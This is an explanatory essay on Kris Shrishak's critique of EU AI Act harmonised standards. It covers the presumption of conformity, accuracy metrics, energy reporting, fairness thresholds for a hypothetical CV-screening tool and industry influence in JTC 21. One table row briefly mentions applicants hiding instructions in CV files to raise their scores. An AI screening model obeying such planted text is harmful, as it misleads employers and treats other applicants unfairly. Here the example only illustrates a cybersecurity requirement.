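# Kris Shrishak's critique of harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

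## What are harmonised standards, and why does the AI Act depend on them?

Kris Shrishak is a public-interest technologist and senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation in Dublin. He leads its work on the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. According to his ICCL profile, he previously researched applied cryptography and internet security at the Technical University of Darmstadt. He worries most that the Act relies on private standards bodies, which may lack both the expertise and the incentive to serve the public interest and protect fundamental rights.

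A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body drafts at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the drafters are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, called their standards "as important as the AI Act itself", because companies that satisfy them "will be treated as having fulfilled the requirements" of the Act, under a legal mechanism several decades older than AI regulation.

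### A method from product law

Until the mid-1980s, European lawmakers tried to write technical specifications into law, product by product, and progress was very slow. In 1985 the member states agreed on a different method, the New Approach. Legislators would set only general requirements, and standards bodies would supply the technical detail. The EU still regulates toys, lifts and machinery this way, under a 2008 revision called the New Legislative Framework. For example, EU law bans toys for children under three that have parts small enough to choke on, and a standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder. If a loose part fits inside the cylinder, the toy fails. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, defends this division of work in *AI standardisation*, arguing that the aims of protection stay in the legislation while the technical detail keeps up with the state of the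 art.

The AI Act applies the same method to software. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes only transparency duties on some others and leaves most alone. Its core, as Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, is the treatment of high-risk AI systems, which face the strictest requirements short of a ban. For example, a company might sell employers software that screens CVs and ranks the candidates. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring as an example of a high-risk use. Under the Act, the company is a "provider", the term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

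The Act defines most of what this provider must achieve as outcomes, without specifying how to measure them. Under Article 9, it must reduce the tool's risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". Suppose the tool ranks applicants who have taken parental leave a little lower than equally qualified people who have not. The Act doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable, or to whom it must be acceptable. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to the standards process last updated in 2025, list "acceptable to whom?" among the questions that a standard could settle.

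Pouget and colleagues expect the AI standards to describe procedures that people with expertise will have to carry out with judgement. They contrast this with food safety, where specialists can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have long experience with the same kinds of product. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) come to a similar view from the engineering side in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. They argue that no general standard can fix thresholds for every sector, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, providers keep updating their models after sale, and an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis. They still consider standards indispensable, because without them every provider would have to invent its own proof that its system is adequate, and every assessor would have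 to judge evidence in a different form each time.

So the Act depends on standards more heavily than toy safety law does, and it leaves far more for the standards' drafters to decide. Much of Shrishak's concern follows from this.

### What the standards are to cover

The European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, which it lists in its public FAQ. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's research centre, the JRC, describes what most of them should contain. The right-hand column below applies each area to the CV-screening tool, using illustrative examples that are not taken from any standard.

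| Area | What it could mean for a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies how the tool could harm applicants, for instance by penalising career breaks, and tests whether its remedies work. |
| Data governance and quality | The provider checks whether the past hiring records behind the tool represent the people who will now apply. |
| Record keeping | The software logs which version scored which application, when, and what the recruiter then did. |
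| Transparency | The employer receives an account of the tool's limits, such as poor results on CVs from abroad. |
| Human oversight | A recruiter can overrule a ranking, and the provider tests whether recruiters are able to do so in practice. |
| Accuracy | The provider justifies its measure of a "good" ranking and the level that it treats as sufficient. |
| Robustness | A badly scanned CV does not produce an arbitrary score. |
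| Cybersecurity | An applicant cannot raise a score by hiding instructions in the file. |
| Quality management | The company has procedures for design, documentation and complaints, and goes on monitoring the tool after sale. |
| Conformity assessment | Someone checks the tool against the requirements before sale; for hiring tools the provider does this itself. |

The JRC wanted standards to give providers clear criteria for choosing accuracy measures and forms of oversight, with results that an outsider can verify. It did not expect a standard to prescribe the same choice for every system. It also warned that many existing international standards protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals. The CV tool's ranking, for example, may pose no commercial risk to the employer but still treat an applicant unfairly.

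Article 40 of the Act adds a request for documents on energy and resource use. *Hope* (2024), an article Shrishak wrote with the researcher Zuzanna Warso, is about how the Act treats environmental harm.

### How a standard comes into being

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the procedure. The CV company would use it to organise its design work, documentation and monitoring of the tool after sale.

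The Commission begins by issuing a standardisation request, a formal decision that sets out subjects and deadlines. It consults the standards bodies and other interested groups on a draft, and representatives of EU governments must approve the text. The standards bodies may refuse the request, though they seldom do. For AI, the Commission adopted its request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. Shrishak published his criticisms of the request three weeks later. The Commission later amended the request to match the Act as adopted.

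CEN and CENELEC draft AI standards through JTC 21, a joint technical committee they set up in June 2021. Denmark's national standards body runs the secretariat, and the committee's working group on "operational aspects" was responsible for EN 18286, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records. Experts from the national standards bodies write the text. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. Their employers often do, although a code of conduct obliges the experts to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole. To take part, a person normally joins a national body's committee, typically for a fee. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), by Luxembourg's standards body ILNAS, advertises "privileged access" to JTC 21 as a benefit of membership.

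The drafts are confidential, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes, so outsiders cannot follow the discussion. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not write the text. A working group passes its draft on when its experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus.

Small choices of wording have legal consequences at this stage. Bisconti and Galisai explain that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. If the drafters write that a provider *should* test its tool on applicants of different ages, a company can skip the test and still conform to the standard. An annex maps each clause to the part of the law it supports.

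Drafters usually prefer to build on an international standard where a suitable one exists. The Commission decided that there was no suitable standard for quality management. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, differs from the Act in its goals and definitions, so the Commission asked for a new document.

The national bodies then hold a **public enquiry**, in which they circulate the complete draft, collect comments from interested parties in their countries and vote on it. EN 18286 reached this stage with a draft dated October 2025. In Germany, DIN sold the draft for 149.80 euros or more.

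The comments go back to the working group, whose experts may accept them, look for a compromise or reject them. Countries often want opposite changes. Pouget and colleagues describe another option, deleting the disputed passage, but the finished standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for. In the CV example, a dispute over how to test for age bias could leave the standard without such a test.

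Only national standards bodies vote on the final text, and a no vote can send the draft back for another round. Under exceptional measures of October 2025, summarised by Longterm Wiki, AI standards planned for late 2026 may skip this final vote if the enquiry has gone well. In that case, national bodies cannot vote on changes the working group makes in response to their comments.

Some European organisations representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment have a special status that lets them take part in the work and comment without joining a national committee. Some receive EU money for this, but they have no vote. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. A civil-liberties group without that status has to go through a national body. A large part of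 the dispute over fundamental rights is about who takes part in practice.

**Assessment and citation.** CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and published it the same month. The standard did not yet have any special force under the AI Act, because the Commission still had to check it against its request and the Act. The Commission pays outside consultants to do this in many fields, but Pouget and colleagues report that it decided to do the check itself for AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the reference to EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 14 October 2026. That was almost three and a half years after the request.

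### The presumption of conformity

Under Article 40, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, authorities and courts must presume that the system meets the Act's requirements. This presumption of conformity applies "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). A regulator can rebut it by showing that the system breaks the law, but the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the regulator.

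Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a harmonised standard gets its legal force from the Commission's citation, and that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". People in the industry often assume that every harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, but the CV company could have followed EN 18286 in full between July and October 2026 without gaining one.

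The other limit is coverage, since a standard on quality management does not establish that the company's training data are representative or that recruiters can overrule the rankings. Even for quality management, the legal position is not entirely clear. The first paragraph of Article 40 applies the presumption to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. A later paragraph of the amended article mentions a presumption for both sections, but it concerns standards for complying with the AI Act and other product laws together. The Commission still cited EN 18286, and a lawyer for a rejected applicant might one day question what legal effect the citation has.

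Providers do not have to use the standards. The CV company can rely on an international standard, an industry guide or its own methods if it shows how these satisfy the Act. Smith points out that this means more documentation and a heavier burden of proof. The company may also face this choice later than it expected, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements.

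Shrishak's remark that companies meeting the standards "will be treated as having fulfilled the requirements" is therefore too broad as a statement of law. It holds only for cited standards and the requirements they cover, and only until someone proves otherwise. It is much stronger as a forecast of how companies will behave. A small firm with a CV-screening tool can buy a standard that the Commission has already accepted, or it can pay lawyers and engineers to build a case for compliance from the text of the Act and then defend that case before a regulator. Most such firms will probably buy the standard, and they are then unlikely to do what it leaves out.

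## What did Shrishak find wrong with the Commission's requests?

If most companies will do little more than the standards require, the Commission's instructions to the drafters matter a lot. In June 2023 Shrishak objected to the word "accuracy" in those instructions. In May 2024 he and Zuzanna Warso objected that the Commission had sent its request too early and had left out energy use. He also doubted that the Commission could check whether the standards bodies serve the public interest.

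The Commission has issued two requests for AI standards, the first of which was M/593 in May 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) formally repealed that request and replaced it with the second, M/613, though M/613 is usually called an amendment. Both of Shrishak's objections concern the first request, so the Commission had a chance to answer them in the second.

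### Accuracy

In March 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, ICCL told the Commission and the legislators that the text contained two technical errors. In *Technical errors in the AI Act* (2022), ICCL called them unintended and easy to correct, and warned that leaving them in would put fundamental rights at risk. Shrishak recalled a year later that one of the errors was that the proposal relied on accuracy metrics. In statistics, accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Shrishak pointed out that a system for diagnosing cancer could have high accuracy and still miss many of the people who are ill, which could be fatal.

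Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people are screened and 10 of them have cancer. System A misses nine of the 10 but correctly clears all 990 healthy people. It is right about 991 people, so its accuracy is 99.1%, but its false-negative rate, the share of ill people it misses, is 90%. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be 99.0% accurate.

Now compare System B, which finds nine of the ten cancers but also raises a false alarm for 50 healthy people.

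| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged, out of 990 | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| False-negative rate | 90% | 10% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 100% | 15% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the success rates for ill and healthy people) | 55% | 92% |

System A scores better on accuracy and precision, and System B scores better on the other two measures. To choose between them, somebody has to decide how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, which testing can't determine. If a missed cancer is *U* times as bad, the total harm from errors is 9*U* for System A and *U* + 50 for System B. The two are equal when *U* is 6.25, and System B is better when *U* is higher.

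Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make this argument at length in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*. They begin with an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected a case could score about as well. They discuss weighting errors by a factor like *U*, and add that even this is ethically contested, because it assumes one can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

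The result also depends on who is tested. In a clinic where half the patients had cancer, System A's accuracy would fall from 99.1% to 55% with no change to the software. Test data can also hide failures for particular groups. A test set balanced by sex and separately by ethnicity may still include too few Black women for the developer to notice that the system works badly for them.

In its May 2023 request, the Commission told the drafters to understand accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" that its makers designed it for, and not to confuse this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure of performance. Shrishak considered this "a step in the right direction", though he found the term "still misleading". The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) already included the same definition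 in a footnote, nine months after ICCL's complaint. The timing is consistent with ICCL having had some influence, but doesn't prove that it did.

One could reply that the Act never relied on statistical accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read as a broad term for how well a system does its job. The Act also requires providers to list their performance measures in the technical documentation, justify them, and report results for the groups of people on whom they will use the system. The provider of System A would struggle to justify a measure that doesn't show that the system misses nine out of ten cancers.

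But the justification is useful only if somebody reads it. Cancer software will often count as a medical device, which an outside body must assess before sale, whereas the CV-screening company assesses its own tool. CV screening also has the same statistical problem. If only 10 of 1,000 applicants suit a job, software that rejects everyone is 99% accurate. Shrishak's point may therefore matter more for hiring than for his own example. His complaint about the word "accuracy" still stands, because the Commission gave its definition to CEN and CENELEC, while a provider reading Article 15 of the Act finds only the word itself.

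M/613 keeps the definition but sets stricter requirements based on it. In the 2022 draft, the European Commission asked for standards "allowing providers to declare" their accuracy measures and levels. Under the 2025 text, the standards must require providers to select and declare these, and to measure and validate them reliably, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters must also set specific measures for certain kinds of system "where justified". These changes are substantive and meet most of ICCL's requests.

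No draft of the general standard on accuracy has been published yet. In its *Accuracy guideline* (2025), AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, expected prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, to become the basis for evaluating both. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date of the German draft edition, though the abstract there describes a standard on transparency. DIN also lists a Part 4 of the same framework, on accuracy alone, which began only on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as containing terminology, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector. JTC 21 seems to be moving accuracy, the subject of Shrishak's complaint, into its own document, which would be among the later standards to arrive.

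iTeh Standards' *M/593* lists a narrower draft, a 56-page document on evaluating computer vision, the kind of software that would read a photograph of a mole. The draft includes guidance on selecting and interpreting performance measures, and requirements for calculating them. This could stop a provider from choosing a measure carelessly, but it is much less likely to settle how many missed cancers are too many. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the general standard to have the same limitation, because standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions. If they are right, the provider will choose *U*, and a regulator may or may not question the choice later.

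ICCL was right that the error was easy to correct, at least in the wording, because a footnote was enough to distinguish accuracy from statistical accuracy.

### Asking before the law was final

In their 2024 article, Warso and Shrishak wrote that the Commission had sent its request "in a rush", many months before the legislators finished the Act. This risked having the drafters work from a text that would later change.

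The Commission explained in the recitals to its 2022 draft request that it wanted to start the technical work early so that standards would be ready when the Act began to apply. It expected the law to change and said it might amend the request once the Act was final, with later harmonised standards building on the earlier work. At that stage, it set a deadline of 31 January 2025.

Later events mostly support this reasoning. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) explains that nobody had previously developed detailed technical specifications of this kind, based on product safety law, for AI's risks to fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays by September 2024. If the Commission had waited until the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the drafters would have started more than fourteen months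 later, and the delays would probably have been worse.

Because the Commission sent its first request early, it later had to replace the whole annex that sets out what each standard must contain. The 2022 draft had used its own wording for many of the requirements. For example, it called for the standard on human oversight to cover systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and to require at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. M/613 mostly requires the drafters to cover every element of the relevant article of the final Act. They received this corrected version in June 2025, almost eleven months after the Act entered into force and only ten weeks before their new deadline of 31 August. It would be fairer to criticise the Commission for updating its request slowly than for sending the first one early.

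### Energy use

The omission of energy was a more serious fault, and Warso and Shrishak made it part of a larger argument that legislators had relied on the hope that AI would help the environment and had done little about the harm AI itself does to it. They noted that systems which generate text and images use far more energy than systems built for a single task, and that data centres also consume water and minerals. They found only a few duties in the Act that address these effects. Providers of general-purpose models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks, must document energy consumption, but may estimate it from the computing resources they used. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious harm to the environment. Much of the rest is voluntary or depends on standards.

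Under Article 40, as published at ai-act-law.eu, the Commission's request "shall also ask for" documents on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and on developing general-purpose models in an energy-efficient way. Warso and Shrishak observed that the 2023 request did not ask for these documents. A further request would be necessary, and they could find no date for it or for the resulting standards. The Commission had given itself four years to assess progress.

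The Commission had an excuse for leaving energy out of M/593 in 2023, because it was working from its own proposal, whose requirements for high-risk systems, as listed in the 2022 draft, did not include energy. It no longer had that excuse by June 2025, yet in M/613 it requested documents on the same ten subjects, none of which is energy or resource use. The January 2025 draft had already stated that the list "remains unchanged". The general part of M/613 includes environmental protection among the public interests that standards should protect, but this gives the drafters nothing specific to deliver.

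*Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, refers to a standardisation request that covers the energy use of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Article 40 requires the request to cover this, but neither M/593 nor M/613 does. Bundesnetzagentur does acknowledge that the standards are not yet available and that there are still no detailed rules for documenting energy use.

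Article 40 refers to "requests" in the plural, which could allow the Commission to deal with energy separately. But the article also says "without undue delay", and M/613 came more than a year after Warso and Shrishak had pointed out the gap. The decision gives no reason for the omission. Workload may be part of the reason, since the drafters were already late with ten subjects. Another difficulty, according to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Towards a coordinated global approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* (2026), is that few experts know both AI and environmental science.

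Even if the Commission made the missing request, the effect would probably be limited. Article 40 asks for documents on "reporting and documentation processes", and the Act sets no limit on a system's energy consumption. A standard could show the CV-screening company how to record and reduce its tool's electricity use, but high use would not break the Act.

JTC 21 has meanwhile gone ahead without a request from the Commission. In February 2025 it published a 31-page technical report, which iTeh Standards' *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* reproduces in part. The report describes ways to save energy through software, hardware and the choice of location, and discusses how to estimate a carbon footprint. Its stated purpose is to help develop new standards and support voluntary action by companies.

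The committee's next document is more ambitious. AI Standards Hub's *Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that it was at the pre-draft stage in June 2024, a year before M/613. Its title then referred to "guidelines and metrics", but now refers to "requirements and guidance". DIN dates the German edition of this draft, prEN 18287, to November 2026. The draft covers the whole life of an AI system, from first plans to disposal, and includes rules for reporting environmental impact and methods for estimating indirect effects. ETSI, the third European standards organisation, has produced a similar document, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), a final draft from April 2026.

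Warso and Shrishak were partly too pessimistic about delivery, since a usable European method for measuring AI's environmental impact may appear fairly soon. But companies can ignore it, and it will have no special status under the Act unless the Commission adds it to a request.

The Commission has put its effort into studying how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports a consultation that ran from April to 15 May 2026. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that the Commission asked companies what data they can obtain on the computing resources, electricity and hardware used to train and run models. It wants to use the answers to build a measurement framework and possibly an energy label.

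This could fix one of the weaknesses Warso and Shrishak identified. Companies can currently estimate the energy use of similar models by different methods, so their figures can't be compared. A common method would help, and it matters that everyday use is included because a popular model keeps using electricity long after its training ends. But a measurement framework isn't a standardisation request, and the label is only a possibility.

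The Commission also appears to give energy low priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by MLex, that listed energy reporting among the year's "de-prioritised" items. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying technical standards for general-purpose models while it tests a code of practice, a set of commitments that model providers can sign.

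A member of the European Parliament complained of possible discrepancies between that code and the Act's requirements on energy information, and the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more clarity, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She closed her inquiry in October 2026. The title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) gives the outcome.

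The Commission is moving faster on data centres. It has proposed a common rating scheme and is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Minimum standards could make operators improve their facilities, which would go further than anything Article 40 provides for. But an employer could not use them to find out whether one CV-screening tool uses ten times as much electricity as another in the same data centre.

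## Can standards bodies decide questions of fundamental rights?

The problems with accuracy and energy lay in the wording of the Commission's requests, and better wording could correct them. Shrishak's other objection from June 2023 is harder to address because it concerns the people who draft the standards.

Shrishak wrote that AI systems are "socio-technical", meaning that their effects depend on the people and institutions using them as well as on the software. Civil-society organisations, including ICCL, had therefore questioned the use of technical standards for AI. The bodies that write standards "may have neither the expertise nor the incentive" to serve the public interest and deal with fundamental rights. The Commission told the drafters in its request to give the public interest "a prominent role". Shrishak thought this was important but found it unclear how the Commission would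 check, since some participants' business models may not serve the public interest.

A standards committee's lack of expertise and its members' conflicts of interest need different remedies. A committee that knows too little about discrimination law can recruit a lawyer, but if its members profit from lenient rules, this will help only if they have to take the lawyer's advice into account.

### How much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool?

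A hypothetical CV-screening tool sorts 200 applicants, half of whom have taken parental leave. In both groups, it shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and mistakenly shortlists 20% of the unsuitable ones.

| | No parental leave | Parental leave |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable for the job | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 40 | 24 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 10 | 14 |
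| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 38% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 80% | 63% |

Suitable applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted whether or not they took parental leave, so the company can call its tool fair. But parents who took leave are less likely to be shortlisted overall, so they can call it unfair. To shortlist 50 people from each group, the company would have to add 12 who took leave, at most six of them suitable. Even if it found all six, every suitable applicant who took leave would then be shortlisted, compared with 80% of suitable applicants who did not.

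Gornet and Maxwell point out that many technical definitions of fairness cannot hold at the same time. Their example is COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. It penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness but satisfied another.

The suitability figures may also be wrong. They would probably come from past recruiters' ratings, and if those recruiters marked people down for taking leave, more than 30 of the parents are in fact suitable. The tool would then repeat the recruiters' prejudice and still score perfectly on the first measure of fairness.

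Now suppose that the drafters choose to compare shortlisting rates, and that the parents' rate is 76% of the other group's. The tool passes if the standard requires at least 75% and fails if it requires at least 80%. As with missed cancers and false alarms, testing cannot determine what the threshold should be, so whoever writes it into the standard decides how much worse a parent's chances may be. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) regard how much bias is acceptable as an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies.

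Drafters could prescribe a procedure instead of setting a number. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, described the result he expected. A standard on representative data might list the steps for finding and reducing bias, and a company could "tick all the boxes", yet "the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, conceded in the same publication that focusing on process tends to make it harder to enforce an outcome.

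Shrishak also held industry responsible for "turning a social issue into a technical one". That overstates the lobbyists' influence, since the Commission was extending to AI a method it already used in product law.

### What a standard can certify

Gornet and Maxwell argue that no standard can certify that a system respects fundamental rights. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment among the subjects of technical specifications, but not fundamental rights. A safety standard can set a number for something like fire resistance, but whether an AI system violates someone's rights depends on context, which a judge has to assess. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that a standard should never prescribe which definition of fairness to use, how much unfairness to tolerate or how much performance to give up for fairness.

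They still see many uses for standards. A standard can define the measures so that everyone calculates them the same way, require companies to disclose the results, and describe how to organise risk management. Under such a standard, the CV company would report all three percentages in the table for both groups, and a regulator or court would decide whether the difference between 38% and 50% is lawful.

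One objection is that safety standards contain value judgements too. A limit for fire resistance implies a view about how many deaths are tolerable and at what cost, and engineers have set such limits for decades. The presumption of conformity is also rebuttable, so a judge can still make the final decision on rights. I expect neither point would help an applicant rejected by an AI tool much. A fire is easy to notice, but she sees only her own rejection. She would have to suspect the tool, obtain the results for other applicants and persuade a regulator to challenge a product that the law presumes to be compliant.

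Gornet and Maxwell's proposal also conflicts with what the European Commission wants from a standard. The Commission will judge the AI standards by a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. A standard that listed several measures of fairness and let the company choose might well fail to meet these criteria. *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes the same difficulty for drafters, who risk writing something too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems.

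So far, vagueness looks like the greater danger. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) drew on interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts and on meetings she attended. She concluded that the committee's "AI Trustworthiness framework" risked largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements. She proposes writing standards for particular sectors and uses. A standard for hiring software could at least name the measures that matter in hiring, though somebody would still have to choose between them.

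### Does industry dominate the committee?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil-society organisation critical of corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users clearly described as members, and looked through other online profiles. They found 143 people, including 54 from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

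The researchers could not confirm every person's membership and knew the list was incomplete. They saw no reason to suspect that some kinds of members were more likely than others to declare themselves. But the count may overstate the share of consultants, who sell their knowledge of standards to clients and so have more reason than trade unionists to announce their membership. One of Gornet's interviewees named advertising on LinkedIn as a benefit of standards work.

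Two other counts give different pictures.

| Source | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 self-declared or publicly identified members | 55% from corporations and consultancies, 9% from civil society |
| Gornet | 218 members of the working group on foundational and societal aspects | Three in four "private", almost a third from multinationals |
| European Commission | Experts covered by a questionnaire launched in March 2025 | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

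Gornet's "private" category is broad and includes consumer groups, trade unions and standards bodies. The Commission's figure is more surprising, because officials had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* of January 2025 that industry was still the majority. The questionnaire may have reached a different set of people, or some consultants may have called themselves independent. Outsiders cannot tell, because the results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform. The size of the committee is also uncertain. The Commission spoke of more than 200 experts in January 2025, while Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of over 1,000.

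Industry is probably the largest group, but it may not be a majority. In Corporate Europe Observatory's own count, corporations make up 38%, and the share exceeds half only if consultancies are included.

Membership is also a poor guide to influence. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert saw people from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, then realised that they all had the same line manager. Shrishak explained how this can happen. A small German firm joins the German standards body, whereas Google can join several national bodies and settle the matter "before it comes to the table". Companies can also submit their internal policy on a subject as material for the draft, and so "set the frame".

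Gornet's interviews support Shrishak's point about incentives, but they also show that conflicts of interest in the committee extend beyond Big Tech. Her most candid interviewee, who ran a small company, described telling large firms, "We are writing the standards that will regulate you", and then offering to help them comply. Another explained that experts can steer a standard's requirements towards a product their company is developing.

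Large companies lost the best-documented dispute, however. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited it. The argument delayed work by more than a year, and the Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable. JTC 21's experts also challenged an international definition of risk that would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. The convenor of the quality management working group comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

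Corporate Europe Observatory has good evidence that large companies have advantages in the committee, but much less evidence that they control the results. Still, some of its interviewees suspected that Big Tech welcomed delay in Europe because it preferred to keep the work at the international level, where civil society is weaker. Hennessy and Mügge quote an EU forum's finding that some international committees had rejected applications from organisations representing trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups.

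### Time, money and votes

Gornet found that experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil-society experts struggled to find the time and money. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), an account of the same interviews, reports that experts of all kinds found the procedures hard to understand and saw a general shortage of people. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to documents.

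On average, the Commission gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental organisation ECOS and €366,000 to the trade-union confederation ETUC for standards work on all subjects. It says EU money offsets most of their costs, but concedes that long procedures and a lack of skills still hold them back. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. ECOS mostly just monitors the AI work, which may be another reason energy use has received so little attention.

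However, only the national standards bodies vote, and civil society is least represented in them. Corporate Europe Observatory put civil society's share of the French AI committee at 4%, and found two civil-society members among the 89 on the British one. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Gornet adds that some countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, vote like any other member. The British committee can therefore help decide how to apply an EU law, while the European Trade Union Confederation can only comment.

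### Has the committee gained the expertise?

Shrishak's criticism about expertise has lost some of its force since 2023. The 2024 paper *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* still described the vast majority of JTC 21's participants as industry representatives with technical backgrounds. But the Commission names several newcomers with other expertise, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights organisation 5Rights. It considers civil society far better represented in this work than in standardisation for other product safety laws.

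ETUC has chaired JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness since the group began in January 2023, five months before Shrishak's comment. The group organised the membership questionnaire and proposed measures to widen participation, and it reviews the ETUC newsletter on AI standards. Its proposals and the questionnaire's results are on the internal platform.

In 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) signed a memorandum with CEN and CENELEC, agreeing to contribute research and legal expertise to JTC 21. This is the most direct answer yet to the complaint about expertise, but it came more than two years after the Commission's first request. FRA can explain to the drafters what discrimination law requires, but this doesn't change what their employers stand to gain from the standards.

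### How does the Commission check?

The Commission gave its fullest answer to Shrishak's question because Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reports that she opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how the Commission manages the standards process and reviews its results. This was separate from her inquiry into energy data.

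In its reply, the Commission accepted that EU case law requires it to monitor the work in detail. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have involved small businesses and civil society. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

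Hennessy and Mügge confirm that this supervision is unusually close. They examined more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people off the record. Two committee members told them that Commission officials had intervened when a draft strayed from the Act. The researchers treat this claim with caution because they could not verify it. They also warn that heavy interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation, which rests on its independence.

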